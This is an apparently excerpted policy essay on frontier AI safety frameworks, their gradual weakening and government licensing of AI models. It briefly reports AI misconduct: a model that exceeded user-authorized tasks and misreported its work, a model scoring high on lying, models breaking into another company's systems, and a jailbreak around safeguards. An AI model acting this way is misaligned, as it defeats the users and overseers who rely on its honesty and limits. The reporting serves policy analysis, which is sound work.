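Frontier AI developers have written something like license conditions for themselves. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first major safety framework, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Each company named dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and described the safeguards the model would then need. Some laws now require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the companies still choose most of the content. Their record therefore gives some idea of how much pressure safeguards come under when no outside body can refuse permission.

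Anthropic's original promise was the strictest. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

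All three companies' policies also include a clause in case their rivals are less careful. METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, recommended such a clause in 2023 because it feared that otherwise only the careful companies would slow down.

| Framework | What the company says about less careful rivals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, after consulting governments | AI might be needed for defense |
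| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules | One company's safeguards do much less good if others have none |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level without matching ones | Anthropic would add little to the risk that already existed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have changed the overall risk |
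| Anthropic, February 2026 | It does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry on its own | A pause by one company could leave the least careful ones in the lead |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act. These conditions are worth having, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met them. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, objected that competing companies should have no discretion to abandon vital safeguards. If two companies have clauses like these, each may also weaken its safeguards because the other did.

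The clause Anthropic adopted in March 2025 required only a careless competitor, not an emergency as its first one had. Anthropic also changed other rules gradually. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). It said the shorter interval had led to rushed, less thorough tests. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next danger level before its models reached the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the model's filters, which had little to do with insiders.

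Each reason is plausible, but so were the engineers' reasons for accepting damaged O-rings. Some changes during this period also strengthened the rules. Anthropic added new danger thresholds, for example for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Counting the changes would therefore not show whether the industry's rules were getting stricter or looser. A change to a commitment to stop deserves more weight than most, because that commitment determines what a company does when its other safeguards are not ready.

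### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 dropped the old commitment to pause and separated what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements.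 The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect such models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do that alone. He also believes rigid promises can make safety worse, because they can pull staff away from more useful work and because people who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording without serving its purpose.

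Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky also wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His account is unusually good evidence of the pressure, because he was inside the company and had no obvious reason to invent it. His belief that the judgments stayed sound is weaker evidence, because the managers Vaughan studied had believed the same of theirs.

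Rasmussen's preferred remedy does not work well here, because Anthropic cannot yet make the boundary visible. When a measurement is ambiguous, someone has to decide what happens by default. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were needed. A pause would be a much greater burden, and the company decided not to make it the default.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic loses least by waiting in these situations. The promises do not cover a close race with one careless rival, where the temptation to neglect safety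 is greatest. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it might pause in other cases too, and wrote in version 3.4, from July 2026, that it would "strongly consider pausing", which still leaves the decision open.

Whether this was drift depends partly on what the policy's founders intended. Karnofsky, who helped develop such policies in 2023, says he always expected to revise the first version and never made a voluntary pause a core goal. By his account, the new policy is closer to what he wanted. But he accepts that many people understood the old one as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Someone who supported the policy because of that promise would have rejected version 3.0. Anthropic made the rewrite openly, in one large step and with published reasons, so it does not match the unnoticed decline that Rasmussen describes. The earlier weakening of the rival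 clause is a closer match.

### Alleged breaches at other companies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of when AI companies change their safety policies and when it thinks they have broken them. Gallagher describes three examples from the year before her article.

- In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.
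- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project believes that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own, and that OpenAI did not fully provide them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability.
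- The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think model that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new risk tests whenever performance rose materially. It first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the update had been running on a new model all along.

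The xAI case is the clearest, because the company had published a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. The later model's score of 49% resembles the Gujarat auditors' dust readings, which clustered just below the legal limit, although a single result isn't enough to show manipulation. The other two cases depend on how a rule is interpreted, and the Midas Project's interpretations may not be neutral, because it campaigns for stricter oversight. But the companies were interpreting their own rules, with a product waiting for release and nobody to overrule them. Even an honest disagreement will tend to end in a release under those conditions.

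In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, released a broader review. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, which they called "moving the goalposts". Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic did best with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

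The grades depend on what the reviewers value, and several reviewers were already worried about advanced AI. They relied mostly on public documents, which favors companies that publish a lot, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questions. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Four companies retreated from the same kind of promise, which is stronger evidence of a shared pressure than any single case, though the later ones may have found their retreat easier to defend because another company had gone first.

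### Where safeguards held

If competition always defeated voluntary rules, companies would not adopt expensive safeguards or hold back finished models, and they have done both.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Making them work took years of cooperation between departments that had other priorities. Some customers wanted exemptions because the filters blocked their legitimate requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like its policy, although he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar filters. Version 3.0 of the policy also added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave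 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request an outside review.

OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. It had been releasing models quickly, launching GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models a week before the news broke (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers would have used GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in the coding tool Codex for more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

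Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it kept to the tasks users had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had also recently paused work on other models over similar concerns.

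This is good evidence that a company can resist the pressure, at least sometimes. But this case was easier than some. A coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's customers would have been among the first to suffer. OpenAI was also already selling a strong model, GPT-6 Astra. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly but put everyone else at risk, at a company that was falling behind. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. A different management could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same test results.

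### Would a license for every rival remove the pressure?

Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 include an argument for regulation. If one careful company can't reasonably pause alone, a rule that binds every company would let all of them be careful. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must prove their systems safe, and whether the proof is good enough. In the Axios article *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the companies brought the problem on themselves by resisting laws that would have made their voluntary promises binding.

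Suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and a proper safety test would cost $200 million and take three months. A company that tests alone also loses $1 billion in sales to its rival during the delay, so testing costs it $1.2 billion in total. If both companies must test to get a license, neither takes sales from the other, and testing costs each only $200 million. Companies that wanted to test but could not afford to do it alone would probably welcome this requirement.

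But a company that secretly skips the test while its rival obeys still gains $1.2 billion. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $2.4 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Gallagher points out that the largest fine under California's current law on safety frameworks is $1 million per violation. A regulator that can take a model off the market has a much stronger threat, if it is willing to carry it out. Under a common license, companies can therefore no longer excuse cutting corners by saying that everyone else does, but deterring secret cheating also requires good inspection and credible penalties.

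Some of the pressure does not come from rivals. Drug regulators do not compete for sales, yet their approvals surge in December. Karnofsky doubts that coordination is the main problem in AI. If companies would want to move fast even without rivals, many will resist a common rule and later try to loosen it.

A common license also leaves companies racing to be first to get approval. Boeing and Airbus both need the FAA's approval to sell their aircraft to American airlines, but Boeing still hurried the 737 MAX because Airbus was ahead. The drug studies show that some of this pressure falls on the regulator. Drug companies all face the same approval process, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it, but they can press Congress to make it faster, and Congress can press the FDA.

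Foreign rivals are harder to regulate. A country can require a license for every model sold there, including foreign ones, just as the FDA reviews imported drugs. This protects domestic companies from unlicensed competition at home, but it doesn't stop a foreign developer from building a more capable model and selling it elsewhere or supplying it to an army. Domestic companies would then urge their government to relax the licensing rules so they could keep up, and ministers would have their own reasons to listen.

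In banking, competition between countries has delayed rules even though regulators share an international agreement. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest Basel rules by a year, to 2027, to allow time for American plans to become clearer. It did so because it did not want to move too far ahead of a competitor, not because it had changed its mind about the risk. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules on AI, including their standards of evidence, to avoid the same kind of race. The Basel case suggests that an agreement can slow a race between governments but will not end it if each government can delay its own part.

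The larger a country's lead, the less foreign competition matters. If the nearest foreign developers are a year behind, a government can hold a model back for three months and its companies will still be ahead. If those developers are one month behind, the government faces the choice Anthropic faced in February 2026, and it may decide the same way.

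## Misuse of the licensing power by governments

A government that can relax a licensing rule to help its companies compete can also use the rule to reward or punish a particular company. Officials might delay one application because the company's owner criticized the president, or speed up another after a donation. They can apply this pressure without refusing a license.

### Pressure without a refusal

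A drug company wants to be in good standing with the regulator when it submits its next drug, and Carpenter and Ezell see this as a strength of drug approval. But officials can also exploit this dependence. A developer that will need permission for another model in four months has a reason to do officials a favor today, and to accept an unfair decision instead of suing. Broad discretion makes such abuse easier, because officials can find a respectable reason to approve or refuse. Secrecy does too, because outsiders can't compare how officials treated similar applicants.

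The power to delay a license may let officials pressure a developer without making an explicit threat. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this point in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and brings in $100 million a week for 12 weeks, until a competitor's launch drives the price down. The developer makes $200 million. If officials take four weeks longer to review the model and the competitor's launch date doesn't change, the developer loses $200 million instead.

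Officials can also change what they ask for. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and public AI services to register and pass a security assessment in 2023. Regulators later began to withhold approval until a model's answers fitted "core socialist values", which turned registration into a license. Loesel fears that American officials who first ask whether a model helps build cyberweapons will eventually ask why it disagrees with federal policy. China is weak evidence for that, since its government censored the internet long before it registered algorithms. But the example shows that officials can turn a filing requirement into a veto when they are free to leave filings unanswered.

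### How the US government came to control AI releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It could help banks and hospitals repair their systems but also help criminals break into them, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), though some officials wanted only to see models early, without the power to block their release. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) noted that month that the executive branch had no clear authority to make such vetting compulsory.

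President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had rejected a draft with a 90-day review because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Under the final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities.

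The order does not define a trusted partner. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the order also sets no date by which anyone else may use a model, so a developer and the government could limit it to a small group indefinitely. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and under another, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

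Ten days later the government used a different power to block two models. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger, but that the company understood someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

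Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25. OpenAI complied the next day, releasing the model to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it.

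Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported that the company had agreed to add guardrails against the misuse of Fable's hacking abilities. The Commerce Department's own AI laboratory had tested the new filter. On July 8 the administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and it launched the next day. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most sensitive models. The White House said participation was voluntary.

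On August 4, officials showed the framework called for in the June order to companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Developers of open-source models largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

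The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the text and its legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed very little. In early November the government declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

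### Security measure or favoritism

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest critical account. Its author, Adam Conner, works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Because the rules are secret, he says, the president could let the Republican Party use a powerful new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Conner does not allege that either has happened. He also grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

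The administration cited national security. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a coherent reason for a short delay. The White House had also presented the June order as a cybersecurity measure in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

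Suspicion of other motives dates to February, when the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Allies of the administration have denied that this dispute influenced the June directive.

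Some facts support the denial. The government also restricted OpenAI's model, which *Fables*, in the newsletter Longer Ramblings, took as a sign of a general policy, and it restored Anthropic's models once the company had changed its safeguards. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, when customers already depended on the product. The government also issued the order before it had set up the tests it was supposed to base such decisions on. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Steptoe described the jailbreak as slightly more serious than Anthropic had, because in one case the model had also shown how to exploit a flaw.

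Nobody outside the government can determine its motive from this evidence. Ball, who knew many of the people involved, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". With a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether Fable failed it and GPT-5.5 passed.

Conner is too confident that the export controls were an implicit threat that made OpenAI's cooperation voluntary in name only. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. OpenAI may have been cautious for its own reasons or hoped to gain from good relations with officials. Still, Sam Altman told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", and he would have known by then what could happen to a company that declined to cooperate.

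### Whether licensing concentrates power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and advocate of open-source software, predicted this kind of trouble three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues. His argument begins with the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a pen that cannot be used to write a threat. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The people who still have the full model can study it, alter it and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

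Howard argues that this gap would itself become dangerous if AI became extremely powerful. Ambitious people would try to get jobs at the few companies with full access, or at the agency that decides who gets it. The licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world". He would rather regulate risky uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let many people examine open models and build defenses against their misuse.

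Part of this happened in 2026, when the government and a few companies decided which organizations could use the best models, and a small firm had no way to apply. Howard's remedy is less convincing. He relies on defenders outnumbering attackers, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a hospital may take months to install a repair. Early access for defenders, which the June order was meant to arrange, is a reasonable answer to this problem if it is brief and the access rules are fair. Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does no harm until somebody uses it. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that their models had broken into another company's systems, in Anthropic's case during its own testing.

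Power may also concentrate without licensing, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models. An unlicensed company with a model far ahead of the rest would have the same advantages over the public that Howard describes, and no official could stop it from abusing them. His argument is stronger against an agency that can choose which applicants to license than against one that must license every applicant who passes a public test.

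### Broadcast licenses

The record of official pressure on license holders is much longer in American broadcasting. Since 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has licensed radio and television stations under the Communications Act to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Act forbids the FCC to censor stations, and the First Amendment protects what they broadcast.

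President Nixon tried to use broadcast licenses against The Washington Post, whose parent company owned two television stations in Florida. In September 1972, while the newspaper was investigating the Watergate burglary, a White House tape recorded him saying that the Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" when it needed a renewal. Stations then had to renew their licenses every three years, and outsiders could apply for the same license. Within a few months, several groups challenged the stations' licenses, and some of their members had ties to Nixon. No one has proven that the White House organized these groups.

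The company kept both licenses, and the newspaper continued its investigation. An open procedure before a commission of several members, the FCC's habit of renewing established stations, and the collapse of Nixon's presidency all protected the company. But a smaller owner might have given in. The publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defense took two and a half years and cost more than a million dollars, and that the company lost over half its market value.

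Congress later blocked the method Nixon's friends had used. Under a 1996 law, the FCC must renew a station's license if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The FCC may consider a rival applicant only after it has refused the renewal. The law also extended license terms to up to eight years. This change has mostly worked, in that presidents have not been able to take a network's stations away by finding someone else to run them.

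Officials could still withhold other approvals. In January 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed. One was about a CBS interview with Kamala Harris that Trump was already suing the network over. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's consent to transfer its station licenses in a merger with Skydance. Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million in early July, and the FCC approved the merger about three weeks later, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias. Both Carr and Paramount said the settlement and the approval were unrelated.

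That September, after the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Within hours, Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval to buy a competitor, announced that it would drop Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. Viewers canceled subscriptions to streaming services run by Disney, which owns ABC. Even the Republican senator Ted Cruz compared Carr's words to a gangster's threat. ABC brought Kimmel back in less than a week. In January 2026, the FCC warned that talk shows might have to give rival political candidates equal time. The next month, Stephen Colbert said that CBS's lawyers had kept his interview with a Senate candidate off the air. CBS said it had only advised him about the equal-time rule.

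In his defense, Carr argues that broadcasters owe the public a duty in return for free use of the public airwaves. Congress did write this duty into law, but so vaguely that an official can invoke it against almost any program. The anti-censorship clause did not help much either. Companies changed their programs in anticipation, so the FCC never had to issue an order that a court could strike down. The commission's independence also proved weaker than it looked. In December 2025 Carr told senators that the FCC was not independent, and the agency removed that word from its website the same day.

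Paramount's next deal, the purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, has raised similar suspicions. In July 2026 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for journalists' rights, sued Paramount's officers and directors over the deal. The foundation alleged that they had traded editorial independence for favorable treatment by the administration, but it could not stop the purchase.

Publicity protected Kimmel more than the law did. Carr made his threat in public, so viewers, senators and employees knew what to object to. An official who asked an AI company in a confidential meeting to make its model less critical of the president might face no such objections.

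### Judging the safeguards

Several critics accept that the government should review dangerous models but want to limit how it does so. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls for public criteria, a maximum review period, written reasons and a right of appeal. Conner adds court review and a possible override by Congress.

The government could publish its criteria without revealing its classified tests. De Mooy notes that export rules have long stated which strengths of encryption need a license, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. With published criteria, a developer could predict whether its model needed a review, and rivals could notice if officials made an exception. The criteria have to be specific, because a vague standard leaves too much to the official applying it. Broadcasters have always had to serve the public interest, but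 they could never predict how the next chairman would interpret that.

Time limits are harder to design. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. This would address the problem of governments using delay to pressure developers. But drug regulators seem to make more mistakes when they hurry to meet a deadline, and release by default would reward a developer that answered questions slowly.

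The Supreme Court set out a better arrangement in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. It ruled that the board must, within a short fixed period, either issue a license or go to court and prove its case. An AI regulator could likewise have one brief extension to collect missing evidence, then need a judge's permission to wait longer. An honest regulator could usually get that permission, but one that was stalling would have to justify the delay. American law may require something like this anyway. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classes limits on releasing open models or on customers' access as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts treat such restraints with great suspicion.

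Written reasons would have helped in June, when Anthropic had to guess what it was accused of. Officials can invent reasons, but written ones are harder to apply selectively. If they write that a model is too dangerous because it can find a certain kind of flaw, they will have trouble approving a competitor's model that finds the same flaw. The regulator could keep the technical details secret and still publish the decision, its legal basis and its duration.

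Court review only works if the courts have jurisdiction and act quickly. The 2018 export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution, but that is harder to prove than that officials ignored the evidence. Informal pressure is also hard to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that New York's insurance regulator had pressed companies to stop doing business with it. The following year, an appeals court ruled that the official was immune from damages. That ruling came seven years after the events, while a developer with three months to recover its costs would need a decision within days.

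A congressional override would be difficult to use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without sending the president a bill to sign or veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority that both houses need to override a veto. A more effective rule would let restrictions expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress passed a law extending them. The president would then need Congress's support to continue a restriction. This rule would suit a dispute over a single model better than a lasting danger, since a divided Congress might fail to extend a restriction that was plainly needed.

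Ball proposes giving officials fewer chances to pressure companies. As SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarizes his plan, the government would regulate AI companies instead of individual models. Government-certified independent auditors would check each company against its own published safety framework. Officials would no longer decide on every launch, so they could not threaten to delay one. The problem, Ball argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a model cleared.

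Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had joined the company to build a policy team. He therefore has an interest in faster releases, although he wrote that the proposals were not OpenAI's. His plan would make abuse by officials harder, though they would keep some leverage through their power to certify auditors. It would also leave room for abuse by companies, which would write the standards against which auditors judged them. If companies also chose and paid the auditors, they could expect reports like those in Gujarat before the reform. It seems better to license the company, have outsiders set minimum standards, and let officials stop a particular model only briefly unless a court agrees to an extension.

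### Drift or a missing law

In the American episode, the government's control became stricter. Within about two months, it went from an informal interest in Mythos to taking the model off the market. Most of Volokh's examples of slippery slopes also move toward stricter control. The episode is not drift as defined here, because the government did not permit more or relax its safeguards. It is also not a case of officials misusing a licensing regime set up by a legislature, because Congress had passed no such law for AI.

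There was, however, a licensing regime for exports, which forbids companies to send certain technology abroad without permission and has long treated releasing it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. In June officials used that power to stop Americans as well from using an American product. Rizzo and Whitman had warned that officials might stretch the rules in this way.

A law written for AI could have settled who may block a model, on what evidence and for how long. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The think tank Third Way wants compulsory vetting to replace ad hoc decisions by the White House. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out for Congress the choice between voluntary and compulsory testing.

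The government acted without rules because there was no law, but broadcasters had both a law and a ban on censorship, and officials still found ways to press them. The temptation to apply pressure therefore seems inherent in any arrangement where a company must keep returning to officials with broad discretion for approval. Lawmakers can reduce how often this happens and make each instance public. They would also have to look beyond the license itself, because after Congress protected renewals in 1996, officials could still use mergers to press broadcasters. An AI company also depends on the government for export permits, defense contracts and power for its data centers. Refusing to create a license would leave those dependencies in place, and Anthropic's dispute with the administration began over a contract.

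## What happens after accidents, and when none can be afforded

Many of the reforms described so far followed a disaster. After two crashes, Congress limited what Boeing could certify for itself, and Japan made its nuclear regulator independent after Fukushima. A licensing regime can weaken for years and still recover if an accident prompts reform, but only if people draw the right lesson from the accident and the first accident is small enough to survive.

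### Whether careful organizations can avoid accidents

Some accidents may happen even when nobody has relaxed a rule. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain technologies are bound to fail, and that extra safeguards may create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

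Perrow blamed two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Safeguards can also contribute to such accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

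Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious. His argument supports a ban even without drift, because the accident would happen with all the license's safeguards still in place.

Other researchers studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They attributed this record to expertise, the priority given to safety and constant attention to small failures. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summarized their belief that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

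Neither theory fits the evidence well. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mines and refineries, which he rated as less prone to such accidents, have many. The organizations held up as highly reliable had an easier task than proponents of the other theory supposed. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a flight in bad weather.

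Dulac and colleagues add that the reliable organizations understood their technology almost completely. NASA, by contrast, had granted over 3,000 waivers that let the space shuttle fly with unresolved problems in critical parts. Frontier AI developers are closer to NASA's position because they can't yet reliably predict how a new model will behave.

Leveson and colleagues reject the idea that accidents are normal across any entire industry, because engineers can often choose a simpler or more loosely coupled design. That seems right, and it means a regulator could demand safer designs. But these designs are often less efficient, so license holders have a reason to resist them.

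### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared the two theories using the American military's handling of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He found a long series of near misses in the archives, although the absence of any recorded accidental detonation had made this look like an easy case for the optimists.

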